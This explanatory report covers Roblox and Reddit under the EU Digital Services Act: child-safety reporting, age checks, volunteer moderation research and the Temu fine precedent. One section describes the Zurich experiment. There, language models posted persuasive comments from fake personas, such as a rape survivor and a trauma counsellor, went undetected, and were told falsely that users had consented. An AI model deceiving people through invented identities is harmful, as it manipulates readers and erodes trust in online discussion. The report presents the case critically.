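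A report is a notice that a company sends to NCMEC's CyberTipline when it becomes aware of suspected abuse material, online enticement or child sex trafficking. US law requires companies to send one, wherever in the world the user is. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* defines enticement as communicating online with someone believed to be a child in order to commit a sexual offence or an abduction. Nobody has to confirm a crime before a company sends a report. One report can name several children, and several reports can concern the same child or image.

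The number of reports a company sends can differ greatly from the number of crimes. Amazon's AI division sent about 1.1 million reports in 2025, and after human review Amazon determined that 99.6% were false alarms, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Nothing suggests that Roblox's reports have a false alarm rate close to that, but it would be impossible to tell from the total alone.

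Roblox accounted for about 0.3% of the 21.3 million reports that NCMEC received in 2025. Meta sent nearly 11 million, Snapchat about 752,000 and the chat service Discord nearly 490,000. Abuse images and videos are the largest category of reports, and Roblox does not let users share images or videos in chat. Its total would probably be lower even if grooming were common there, so these figures do not show that Roblox is the safest of the four.

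The increase is also hard to interpret. Roblox (2025) gave its 2024 total as 24,522, so the number of reports rose by 167% in a year. The company attributes the rise to better detection, according to PC Gamer's *US Senate launches investigation into Roblox*. The REPORT Act, which the United States passed in 2024, probably contributed as well. It extended mandatory reporting, which already covered abuse material, to enticement and trafficking, and enticement reports from all sources rose by 158% in 2025. If most of Roblox's reports concern enticement in chat, which seems likely on a service without shared images, its increase is close to the overall rise in enticement reports. Abuse on Roblox may still have grown, but it is impossible to tell from these figures.

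In March 2026, NCMEC wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, about eight companies whose reports it found deficient. The committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* summarises NCMEC's criticism of Roblox. NCMEC said the company had failed to identify which child was the victim in reports about chats. It also said Roblox had sent very few reports of sadistic online exploitation, in which groups push children to harm themselves or others, compared with the number that members of the public sent about the platform. NCMEC called Roblox a "primary location where suspects meet and recruit minors for abuse".

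Roblox rejected the claim that its reports had significant quality problems, but agreed that those listing several children could be clearer. On sadistic exploitation, it said it could not look into the cases because NCMEC had given it only totals, without usernames. It added that if an offender on Roblox merely suggests moving to another service, it would probably have nothing to report. This is a reasonable explanation for part of the gap, but it also means that Roblox's totals can miss cases in which a child met the offender on Roblox.

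The two sides met on 24 April to go through old reports. Roblox (2026) told Grassley afterwards that some people it had labelled "victims" may have been bystanders in a conversation. It had since changed its reporting threshold to exclude reports that the police could not act on. Its total number of reports for 2026 may therefore fall even if children are no safer. In August NCMEC said that Roblox had significantly improved the way it identified victims and was working on its reports of sadistic exploitation. Those improvements help the police after an incident, but they are little guide to how often incidents happen.

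Police forces in England and Wales recorded more than 660 reports involving Roblox in 2025, up 87% in a year, according to figures that ITV News obtained through freedom of information requests and that appear in STV News' *‘It’s where predators get children’*. These figures offer a check that does not depend on what Roblox chooses to report. Many of the reports concern grooming and sexual communications, the same kind of harm that NCMEC and eSafety describe. The youngest alleged victim was five. These reports too are allegations, and greater publicity may have led more parents to go to the police.

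### The Senate inquiry and the lawsuits

Hawley and Durbin lead the Senate subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, and their letter of 12 August opened its investigation into Roblox. They allege that the company appears to put revenue and engagement ahead of children's safety. Citing news reports of individual cases, they write that over the past decade police have arrested numerous people for serious crimes, including grooming, kidnapping, rape and murder, against children they met through Roblox. The cases show that the danger is real, but not how common such crimes are among tens of millions of players or whether better safeguards would have prevented them.

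The senators asked Roblox for information that outsiders still do not have, including how many accounts other users had reported for exploiting minors, how many of those reports a person had investigated, and how quickly banned users return with new accounts. They also asked for Roblox's internal estimates of what it would lose if it required parents to approve every purchase by a minor. Roblox had until 31 August to answer, the same day as its designation in the EU. Its chief safety officer, Matt Kaufman, said the company looked forward to "sharing the facts" about its work to protect children.

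Louisiana, Kentucky, Florida, Texas and Los Angeles County are among those taking legal action against Roblox over alleged failures to protect children, according to PC Gamer. Nebraska sued in March 2026, according to a news report that Hawley and Durbin cite, and Florida had opened a criminal investigation in October 2025. Particle News, which summarises other outlets' reporting, reports more than 140 lawsuits in the United States alleging that Roblox enabled the sexual exploitation of children.

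These remain allegations. Roblox settled with Alabama and West Virginia in April 2026 for more than $23 million, according to Particle News, but a settlement ends a case without a court deciding whether the claims were true. The Attorney General Alliance, an American group, praised Roblox for its willingness to work with policymakers.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns sexual exploitation and contact with adults. There is much less on the ACM's third concern, misleading sales. Neither eSafety's 2026 tests nor CyberTipline reports cover purchases. The senators did ask for Roblox's analyses of spending by age, including how much and how often children buy. If the ACM finds dark patterns, it will have to rely mostly on its own investigation.

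### Facial age checks and separated chat

Roblox's main safeguard against adults contacting children is to check users' ages before they can chat. Users can either let software estimate their age from a camera image of their face or provide a government identity document. Roblox then limits chat between age groups, so an adult stranger should not be able to talk to a nine-year-old. EFTM (2026), an Australian technology site, credits Roblox as the first major gaming platform to require facial age checks for everyone who wants to chat. The site also notes that Roblox leaves chat unencrypted so that it can monitor for suspicious behaviour.

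The software can mistake a young-looking adult for a teenager and admit them to chats meant to be closed to adults, or mistake a 14-year-old for an adult, in which case the child loses protection. Near the border between two age groups, an error of one year is enough to place a user in the wrong group. It is unclear how often either mistake happens on Roblox, because no independent error rate appears to be public. The Australian audit could provide the first one.

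Even an accurate age estimate applies only to the person who was in front of the camera, and someone else may be using the account a week later. Hawley and Durbin asked how Roblox prevents an adult from posing as a child, and whether it has studied how easily people create several accounts or give false ages.

The senators also asked why the new age checks "do not apply to developer-created chat functions". Some creators build their own chat into their games, and the senators assumed that Roblox's checks do not cover it. If that is correct, an adult barred from Roblox's own chat could still contact a child inside a user-made game. The senators also asked whether Roblox's filters for bad language, grooming and contact details work there. A chat function inside a public game would be difficult to leave out of an assessment of risks to minors.

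eSafety did not report in any of its four published findings that an adult got past the facial check, which counts in favour of the check. But the check protects chat, and Roblox gives strangers other ways to find a child. The adults in eSafety's tests reached children through connection requests and forum posts.

### Parental controls

Parents can restrict their child's games by rating, limit screen time and cap spending, and some of these controls now extend up to the age of 15. For the youngest children, chat is off by default unless a parent with a linked account turns it on.

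The controls help only if parents use them, and it is unknown how many do. Hawley and Durbin asked Roblox for the percentage at each age, excluding accounts with only the default controls active. They also asked how Roblox stops a child from opening a second account that no parent supervises. Roblox accepts a credit card as one sign that someone is a parent, so a child who borrows a card could in principle approve their own settings. S&P Global points out that ways around card checks are well documented.

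Baszucki, the chief executive, has told worried parents, "Don't let your kids be on Roblox." That is reasonable advice for an individual family, but it does not answer the ACM, because Article 28 makes the platform responsible for protecting the children who do use it. Parental controls can count among a platform's measures, but they may be a poor defence if few parents turn them on.

They also address only part of the problem with purchases. A spending cap limits how much a child can lose, but it doesn't stop a game from making misleading offers. Similarly, a limit on game ratings protects a child only as far as the ratings are right. Roblox says that games open to younger users go through safety checks, but the number of violent or sexual games that get through also seems to be unknown outside the company.

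Jackson Colaco, a Roblox representative, told S&P Global that improvements in age estimation had made the new account types possible, and that the lawsuits were not the reason for them. But the new account types followed months of pressure from regulators and courts. eSafety thinks such pressure works, and said Roblox had made a number of improvements in response to its concerns.

### Software that looks for grooming

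Roblox also uses software to search for adults who are grooming children. Its best-known system, Sentinel, has been in use since late 2024. It looks for patterns across a conversation, because each of a groomer's messages can seem harmless on its own. An adult might ask a child's age, then whether a parent is at home, and then request a username on another service.

Roblox says Sentinel helped it submit about 1,200 reports of possible exploitation attempts to NCMEC in the first half of 2025. If the company's 65,381 reports for the year were spread evenly, Sentinel contributed to fewer than 4% of those from the first six months. These reports may still be valuable, since a warning during grooming can come before the abuse.

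Kaufman told S&P Global that Roblox's algorithms flag 75% of what the company reports to NCMEC before any user complains. Roblox therefore does not simply wait for children to speak up, but the figure covers only the cases it found. It could still be 75% if Roblox's systems and users together noticed only half of all grooming.

NCMEC's complaint about sadistic exploitation suggests that some cases escaped notice, since the public reported far more of them than Roblox did. The company has asked for details of those reports, and NCMEC agreed to share a list of keywords that might help Roblox find more cases. Roblox has also released Sentinel's code for other platforms to use. Outside experts can therefore study how it works, but they can't measure how many groomers it misses, or how many innocent players it flags, without records of real conversations that only Roblox holds.

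## Reddit: children's data, volunteer moderation and manipulation

Most conversations on Reddit are public, so researchers can study them without the internal records they would need for Roblox's chat. Even so, there is less public evidence for concern about Reddit than about Roblox, and it is more scattered. It consists mainly of a British fine over children's data, academic studies of moderation, and an experiment in which researchers secretly posted AI-written comments.

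No EU authority appears to have opened an investigation of Reddit under the DSA. On the day of the designation, PPC Land listed enforcement cases against X, Temu, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok but none against Reddit. The European Commission's announcement does not mention the fine, the studies or the experiment, and Reddit's user number alone was enough for the designation.

### Who decides what on Reddit

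Reddit has more than 130 million daily users worldwide, who post under usernames and do not have to give their real names. Whoever creates a subreddit becomes its first moderator. Moderators are volunteers, and in large subreddits they work in teams.

In a 2024 filing with California's attorney general, Reddit compared this system to a democracy, because everyone can vote, form communities and share some responsibility for how the platform works. The comparison somewhat overstates users' power, since they vote on posts and comments but generally do not elect moderators, who choose their own colleagues and successors.

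| Who | What they decide |
|---|---|
| Users | How prominent a post or comment is, by voting it up or down |
| Volunteer moderators | Their subreddit's own rules, which posts to remove there, and whom to ban from it |
| Reddit's staff, called admins | The rules for the whole site, which accounts to suspend, which subreddits to close, and which moderators to replace |

A subreddit's rules can be stricter than Reddit's own, but not looser. The moderators of r/AskHistorians, for example, remove short or poorly supported answers that most other subreddits would allow. A moderator can ban someone from one subreddit but not from Reddit as a whole.

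Moderators and staff both rely on automated tools. Each team of moderators can program AutoModerator to remove, for example, posts that contain certain words or come from very new accounts. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* that Reddit gave more moderators access in August 2026 to Rules Hub, an AI-powered tool for managing a subreddit's rules. The company also runs site-wide filters. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Reddit reports more than 23M daily spam views* that its updated AI systems were preventing about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day by July.

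Volunteers do most of the daily moderation, but the company has final authority. In June 2023 thousands of subreddits closed temporarily in protest at new charges for access to Reddit's data, and Reddit told moderators that it could replace those who refused to reopen their subreddits. Since 2024 moderators have needed the company's approval to make a public subreddit private.

Copyright holders send their complaints to Reddit itself, not to the volunteer moderators, so the company's latest transparency report, for the first half of 2026, shows some of the work its staff do. Van der Sar's *Reddit’s Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop* reports that Reddit received 66,221 copyright notices covering 465,803 pieces of content, and removed 258,855 of those pieces. Removals were 19% higher than in the previous six months. Over the same period, the number of subreddits banned for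 repeated infringement fell by 79%, to 118, and Reddit did not explain why.

These figures concern one kind of illegal content and a procedure under US law, so they are little help in judging how Reddit handles threats, hate speech or child abuse material in the EU.

The DSA defines content moderation as something that the provider of a service does, so it is unclear whether the duties to give reasons and offer an appeal cover removals by Reddit's volunteer moderators. Reddit supplies the tools and can overrule the volunteers, which suggests that the duties apply, but the volunteers often enforce rules that Reddit didn't write. Either way, Reddit's coming risk assessment will have to take its moderation system into account.

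### The British fine over children's data

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, fined Reddit £14,472,500 for breaching four articles of the UK GDPR, the country's general data protection law, according to the ICO's *Reddit, Inc* (2026). The ICO announced the fine on 24 February 2026. It had been investigating the company since March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert.

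The more serious finding concerned children under 13. Reddit's terms barred them, but the company did nothing to check ages until July 2025, and the ICO estimated that a large number were using the platform. A company needs a lawful basis for using anyone's personal data, and in the UK a child under 13 cannot give valid consent to an online service without a parent. Reddit did not know which users were under 13, so it had no lawful basis for using their data, according to the ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children’s privacy failures* (2026).

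Reddit allowed teenagers aged 13 and over to use its platform. The ICO also found that, before January 2025, the company had not assessed the risks to children from its use of their data, although the law required it to.

The regulator said these failures had potentially exposed children to inappropriate and harmful content. It did not claim to have shown that particular children were harmed, and it did not say in its announcement how many under-13s it thought were on Reddit.

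Reddit introduced age checks in the UK in July 2025, the same month the ICO sent it provisional findings. Users had to verify their age to see mature content, and new users had to state their age when they opened an account. The ICO was not satisfied with asking new users for their age, because a child can enter a false one.

A Reddit spokesperson initially responded that the company "doesn't require users to share information about their identities, regardless of age", out of concern for their privacy and safety, according to MKFM's *Reddit fined more than £14m over children's privacy failures*. The argument has some force, since collecting identity documents from every user would create a new privacy risk. But anonymity did not stop Reddit from collecting personal data from children it had promised not to admit.

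Reddit appealed to a tribunal on 1 April 2026, and a hearing was listed for March 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*). On 4 December the ICO announced that Reddit had withdrawn the appeal, which makes the fine final and payable in full. Reddit said that it continued to disagree with the decision but was "putting this matter behind us" (Smalley, 2026, *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*). No court or tribunal will now test the ICO's case, including its estimate of how many young children were on the site.

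The fine is substantial but far below the maximum. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Wraight points out that the fine is below £17.5 million, but the limit that applied was probably 4% of turnover. Reddit earned $762 million from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, up 64% from a year earlier, according to PPC Land. Even at the 2025 level, 4% of a year's advertising revenue would be roughly $70 million, nearly four times the fine.

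The fine is based on UK data protection law, not the DSA or the Online Safety Act. The DSA does not apply in the UK, and a different regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act, the British law on harmful content. PPC Land (2026) wrongly described the penalty as a matter of Reddit's duties under the Online Safety Act.

The findings therefore do not show that Reddit broke EU law. They are still relevant background, because Reddit started checking ages in the EU almost a year later than in the UK. If many British children under 13 were using Reddit before July 2025, children of that age in France and Germany probably were too.

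### Age checks and teenage accounts in the EU

Reddit's new rules for accounts in the EU, the rest of the European Economic Area and Switzerland took effect on 24 June 2026, about two months before the designation. Reddit told users it was making the changes "to comply with EU laws", and its help pages name the DSA. By then, the Article 28 duty to protect minors had applied to Reddit for more than two years.

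Reddit sets chat, followers and profile visibility to the most protective option for users aged 13 to 15, who cannot change these settings. Users aged 16 and 17 start with the same settings but can loosen them. Reddit turns off personalised advertising on all teenage accounts.

Reddit had already begun to introduce stricter chat settings and limits on personalised advertising for under-18s worldwide in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Adds Global Teen Safety Features Ahead of Australia Ban* (2025). The main additions in June were the locked settings for the younger group and the age checks for mature content.

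*Youth Protection in Digital Services in the EU* (2026), an analysis by the German law firm SKW Schwarz, presents the changes as a response to regulatory pressure. They came about a week after the last meeting of the Commission's special panel on child safety online, while the Commission was pursuing several pornography sites under the DSA.

Reddit tries to work out a user's age without asking for proof. PPC Land lists the clues that it uses:

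- the user's email address and its domain
- how long the account has existed
- whether the user takes part in subreddits associated with an age group
- any date of birth the user has given before
- the result of any earlier age check

If these clues suggest an adult, Reddit generally asks for nothing more. If they are inconclusive, it may ask for confirmation from the user's Apple or Google account, which passes on only an age range. The user can instead send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Reddit says it never sees the documents and that Persona deletes the information after three days. Users who think Reddit has misjudged their age can ask for a correction.

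This approach spares most adults from showing identification, which suits a site where people discuss their illnesses, debts and marriages under made-up names. But Reddit also hosts a good deal of pornography, for which the Commission's guidelines recommend verifying age. Guessing that a user is an adult from their email address and the age of their account does not verify it, so regulators seem most likely to question this part of Reddit's system.

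The new settings also do little about children under 13, who were the ICO's main concern. A ten-year-old who claims to be 14 would still be on the site, though with a locked account rather than an open one. A child who claims to be 30 gets no protection unless the other clues reveal that they are a child.

Account settings do not protect a child who reads Reddit without logging in. Hutchinson reported that Reddit began to restrict access for logged-out visitors in August 2026. This may narrow the gap, and could also lower Reddit's EU user number, which includes those visitors.

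No one outside Reddit knows how often it gets ages wrong. No regulator appears to have published tests of Reddit's teenage accounts like those eSafety ran on Roblox. Since 10 December 2025, Australians under 16 should no longer be able to use a Reddit account, according to eSafety.

### How well volunteer moderation works

Slaughter and May expect content moderation and misinformation to be Reddit's main challenges under the DSA, because the platform depends on communities that moderate themselves. Researchers have studied this self-moderation for about a decade, and their findings are mixed.

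The most direct evidence against it comes from Park, Seering and Bernstein's *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022). They used software and human reviewers to estimate how many of the comments still visible in the 97 most popular subreddits broke any of eight widely accepted norms, such as those against personal attacks and bigotry. The share was 6.25% in 2016 and 4.28% in 2020 and 2021. Moderators had removed only about one in twenty violating comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020 and 2021.

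Moderators thus missed or chose to leave up about 90% of the comments that the researchers considered violations. Most of these comments were probably legal, since personal attacks were the largest category and rudeness is rarely illegal. Moderators were more likely to remove pornography and bigotry than politically inflammatory remarks. The apparent improvement is uncertain because the margins of error for the two periods overlap.

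Volunteer moderators can change how people behave. *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms* (Matias, 2019) describes an experiment run with the moderators of r/science. A notice setting out the community's rules appeared at the top of a random selection of 2,190 discussions. Newcomers who saw it were more than 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules, and the number of newcomers who took part rose by 70% on average. The notice took almost no effort to post, and it may have worked because people had assumed the discussion would be hostile.

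Moderators who share a harmful community's aims are a harder problem. A subreddit devoted to insulting fat people can have moderators who diligently enforce its rules. Only Reddit's staff can deal with such a subreddit, usually by closing it.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, studied what happened after Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate and the racist r/CoonTown in 2015. Many of their users left Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the subreddits they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

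A larger wave of closures in 2020, covering nearly 2,000 subreddits, had weaker effects. In *The Great Ban*, Cima and colleagues (2024) followed 17,000 affected users through 16 million comments over 14 months. About 15.6% of them left Reddit, and the rest became 6.6% less toxic on average. However, about 5% became over 70% more toxic. One study measured hate speech and the other measured general toxicity, so the gap between 80% and 6.6% is less dramatic than it looks. Neither study can show what the people who left Reddit wrote elsewhere.

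Moderators may also remove too much or the wrong things. Huang, Choi and Wan (2024) found in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* that moderators were more likely to remove comments whose politics differed from their own. This matters under the DSA because very large platforms have to consider fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. Paid moderators can be biased too, but a platform can train and dismiss them, whereas on Reddit the people who set a subreddit's rules often enforce them too. In September 2025 Reddit announced that no one could moderate more than five subreddits with over 100,000 weekly visitors, which limits how far one person's views can spread.

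The system depends on unpaid labour. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) estimates from the activity logs of about 900 moderators that Reddit's volunteers worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. At the going rate for paid moderation, this work was worth $3.4 million a year. This is a low estimate because the logs do not record the time moderators spend reading or discussing a case. The sum is also small enough that Reddit could afford to pay for much more moderation if a risk assessment showed it was necessary.

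There is less research on whether false claims spread on Reddit. *Engagement with fact-checked posts on Reddit* (Bond and Garrett, 2023) examined about 29,000 conversations from 2016 to 2018, with 9.8 million comments, and sorted the claims by the verdicts of three fact-checking organisations. Posts rated false attracted less discussion than posts rated true, and the discussion ended sooner. This is mildly reassuring and fits the idea that downvotes and moderators hold false claims back. But fact-checkers examine only a small and unusual selection of claims, and a health rumour in a small subreddit may never reach them.

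This evidence has two weaknesses as a guide to Reddit in the EU. It comes mainly from large English-language communities, while many Europeans use subreddits in their own languages, where Reddit's staff and automated tools may be less effective. Most of the data also predates 2023, when Reddit restricted access to its data, and volunteers in 2020 did not have to deal with large numbers of fluent AI-written comments.

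### The Zurich experiment

On r/changemyview, a subreddit with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". This makes persuasion easy to measure there, and researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on the subreddit without telling anyone there.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 comments written by large language models on the subreddit r/changemyview, using accounts that posed as ordinary users. One account falsely claimed to be a rape survivor, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The subreddit's rules forbade undisclosed AI content. The researchers also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

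The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, they gave the model only the post. For personalised replies, they first used a second model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. For the third kind, they used a model they had trained on comments that had won deltas.

Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reported that personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with 2.7% for human commenters. The draft described the AI as three to six times as persuasive as people.

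That claim is weaker than it sounds. The researchers randomised the kind of AI reply, but the human comments came from whoever happened to write one, including people who wrote a single hasty line. The AI could also invent personal experiences to suit its argument, which an honest person cannot do. The researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which left fewer than 500 in the analysis. The small gap between personalised and generic replies suggests that knowing the reader's traits added little.

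The experiment is better evidence of how hard such accounts are to detect. According to the draft, no user of the subreddit voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments, although the community has active moderators and members who enjoy finding flaws in arguments. Reddit said later that it had detected many of the accounts, but others kept posting for months. The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers after it was over.

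The moderators told their members about the study on 26 April 2025 and complained to the university. A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan a year earlier and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The university issued the lead researcher a formal warning. It at first argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate to their importance, but after the public reaction the researchers decided not to publish.

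Part of the moderators' anger was about losing a place they had spent years building, where people could change their minds in front of strangers without wondering whether the strangers were real. The moderators of r/science had agreed to take part in an earlier experiment, so a field study on Reddit does not have to be kept secret from moderators. A study of covert persuasion is harder to announce in advance, but the researchers could have asked the moderators first.

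Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and said it would send formal legal demands to the university and the researchers. In May 2025 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would work with outside firms to check whether users were human, while trying to keep them anonymous.

Such a check would make it harder to run dozens of false accounts, but a real person can pass it and then paste in comments written by AI. A political campaign or a company selling supplements could do what the Zurich researchers did, and would have no reason to tell the moderators afterwards. Nobody knows how much of this already happens on Reddit. The comments in r/changemyview succeeded by not looking like spam, so the amount of spam that Reddit's filters catch each day is a poor guide to how common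 such comments are.

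## The duty to assess and reduce risks, with Temu as the precedent

Reddit and Roblox must each have assessed the systemic risks of their service by the day the additional duties begin to apply. Article 34 of the DSA sets out what the assessment must cover, and Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks it finds. In May 2026 the Commission fined the Chinese online marketplace Temu €200 million over an inadequate first assessment, and that case is the best guide so far to what the Commission will not accept.

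### What an assessment has to cover

Article 34 groups systemic risks into four categories, which Peers quotes in an overview of the DSA:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression and the rights of the child
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

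The six areas the Commission named on 31 August are a shortened version of this list, without gender-based violence and public health. Reddit can hardly ignore public health, since people go there for advice about illnesses and medicines.

Only the first category is limited to illegal content. A lawful post can contribute to the other risks, and so can a feature with no user content, such as a notification that prompts a child to return to a game at bedtime.

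Under Article 34, the company must examine how its recommender systems, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising systems and data practices affect each risk. A violent Roblox game with too low an age rating poses a greater risk if the recommender system shows it to thousands of nine-year-olds than if hardly anyone finds it. The company must also examine how it enforces its terms and conditions, since Roblox's ban on leading other users off the platform lowers the risk only as far as Roblox enforces it.

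The assessment must also cover deliberate manipulation, including by fake or automated accounts. The AI-written comments that University of Zurich researchers posted on r/changemyview are an obvious case for Reddit to consider. Companies must also consider regional and linguistic differences, so Reddit cannot look only at its large English-language communities.

A company must weigh how severe and how probable each risk is, but the DSA has no formula or scoring scale for this. Its preamble suggests considering how many people a harm could affect, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to put right. Grooming can deserve more attention than misleading sales even if it is much rarer, because it can lead to sexual abuse, which cannot be undone, while Roblox can refund a sale.

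### When an assessment is due

Reddit and Roblox must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The DSA does not define "critical impact", but an early case against TikTok gives some idea of what the term means.

In April 2024 TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for tasks such as watching videos and could exchange them for vouchers. The European Commission suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risks before the launch, especially the risk of addiction among children. It opened proceedings on 22 April and announced that it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days, and on 5 August the Commission accepted its binding commitments, according to the Commission's supervision page. TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards programme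 from the EU permanently.

By that standard, Roblox would probably need an assessment before it opened voice chat to a younger age group, and Reddit before it let an AI system take over decisions from volunteer moderators. Minor menu changes would not need one. Companies must keep each assessment's supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request, so a company cannot easily write up its reasoning after something has gone wrong.

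### Why the Commission fined Temu

Temu, where outside traders sell goods, has 75 million users in the EU. The European Commission fined the company for the way it had assessed the risk of illegal products, without needing to hold it liable for any single dangerous toy. The findings below come from the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

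Temu based its 2024 assessment on general information about online shopping instead of specific evidence about its own marketplace, such as public reports and product tests. In the Commission's view, this led Temu to seriously underestimate how often customers were likely to come across illegal products.

The Commission had an independent testing organisation buy goods on Temu as a mystery shopper. A very high percentage of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed risks of medium to high severity, because they contained chemicals above legal limits or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child.

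The Commission also found that Temu had not properly examined how its own design could spread illegal products. Its recommender systems might promote them, as might influencers who earn a commission on sales through an affiliate programme. Catalina Goanta, an associate professor at Utrecht University, told Jahangir for *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (2026) that the Commission had never before acknowledged influencer marketing as a risk factor under Article 34.

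The Commission's announcement gives no exact percentages, and a test of selected chargers and toys cannot show what share of everything on Temu is illegal. But customs and market surveillance authorities had also found high rates of non-compliance in the same categories. Jahangir reports that the European consumer organisation BEUC had also tested toys from Temu for phthalates, which are associated with reproductive problems, and found up to 240 times the permitted amount. The Commission did not need a precise rate to fault Temu's assessment, because Temu had made its estimate without closely examining its own marketplace.

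Temu called the fine disproportionate and objected that the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems. The Commission is evidently willing to fine a platform over its first assessment, which ought to worry Reddit and Roblox, because theirs are due within weeks.

If Roblox submitted a general survey of grooming in online games as its risk assessment, it would repeat Temu's mistake. Roblox has its own records, the results of eSafety's tests, and NCMEC's criticism of the company's reports. Reddit likewise has a decade of published research on its volunteer moderators.

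### Two years from designation to fine

The dates in the table come mainly from the European Commission's supervision page. Digital Policy Alert gives 30 September 2024 as the day the additional duties began to apply to Temu. Temu submitted its risk assessment at about the same time, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against Temu under the Digital Services Act* (2024).

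| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | The Commission designates Temu |
| 28 June 2024 | It sends a first request for information |
| End of September 2024 | Temu submits its first risk assessment |
| 31 October 2024 | The Commission opens formal proceedings |
| 28 July 2025 | It issues preliminary findings |
| 28 May 2026 | It fines Temu €200 million |
| 26 October 2026 | It accepts Temu's action plan |

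Temu was fined almost exactly two years after its designation and had an accepted action plan after nearly 29 months. On the same schedule, a fine for Reddit or Roblox over a first assessment would come around the end of August 2028, but PPC Land notes that the DSA sets no deadline for the Commission to finish a case. Formal proceedings could start far sooner, because the Commission opened its case against Temu about a month after receiving the assessment.

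So far, though, the Commission has been slower to question Reddit and Roblox than it was to question Temu. It sent Temu a request for information four weeks after designating it. On 6 November 2026, more than two months after it designated Reddit and Roblox, its supervision page still listed no requests to either company.

A company that has breached the DSA in this way must submit an action plan. Temu had three months to write one. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national Digital Services Coordinators, then had a month to give its opinion, and the Commission had another month to decide.

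The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes the five measures in the plan. Temu will analyse its platform's risks and use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its countermeasures work. It will also assess the limits of its content moderation and examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods and how sellers use its features to promote them. Article 34 already required nearly all of this. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment covering the half-year to 30 November 2026, so it should be due around the end of February.

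### Measures to reduce the risks

Under Article 35, a company must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has identified, and give particular consideration to how those measures affect fundamental rights. It can choose from the measures listed in the article or find others. The examples in the table are illustrative, and neither Reddit nor Roblox has announced them as part of its assessment.

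| Type of measure in Article 35 | Example |
|---|---|
| Changing the service's design or features | Hide children's profiles from strangers on Roblox |
| Changing the terms and conditions or their enforcement | Suspend all the accounts of a banned user, not just one |
| Improving content moderation | Hire staff who speak the language of an understaffed subreddit |
| Testing and adapting algorithms | Stop recommending a game while staff review its age rating |
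| Adapting advertising systems | Keep gambling advertisements away from discussions of debt |
| Strengthening internal testing and supervision | Have staff pose as strangers and try to contact test accounts for children |
| Working with trusted flaggers, expert organisations whose reports get priority | Agree on a fast route for reports from a child protection hotline |
| Cooperating with other companies | Share warning signs about predators who move between services |
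| Informing users | Warn a child who is about to give out a phone number |
| Protecting children's rights | Require a parent's consent before an unknown adult can make contact |
| Labelling deepfakes | Mark an AI-made video of a politician |

Measures on paper are not enough to meet the duty to reduce risks. On 17 November 2026, three weeks after accepting the action plan, the Commission preliminarily found that Temu had also failed to reduce the risk of illegal products. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* criticises Temu's product checks, content moderation and system of sanctions.

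Temu had identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not prioritize them for physical checks, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026). It required test reports for very few products and often did not read the ones it required. Its moderation focused mainly on the information in a listing and on Temu's own terms, and too little on whether the product was safe. The number of human moderators had not kept up with the number of listings. If Temu closed a trader's store, the trader could keep selling through another one.

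These findings are not final, and Temu can still respond to them, but they show the kind of question the Commission asks. On Roblox, a banned adult who opens a new account is the equivalent of the trader with a second store. On both Reddit and Roblox, the Commission could compare the growth in moderation with the growth in content.

### Illustration: an adult contacts a child on Roblox

This example shows how a company could choose a measure to address a risk and then test whether the measure worked. The numbers are invented, and the example is not Roblox's own assessment.

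An adult joins a public game that is popular with ten-year-olds, plays with one of them for an evening and sends a connection request. The child accepts. A week later the adult asks for the child's username on another service.

Roblox would first look for the parts of its service that made this easier. Its recommender system may bring adults and children into the same games. A visible profile lets the adult see what the child likes. The text filter may miss the request for a username. If Roblox bans the adult, they may be able to set up a new account within minutes.

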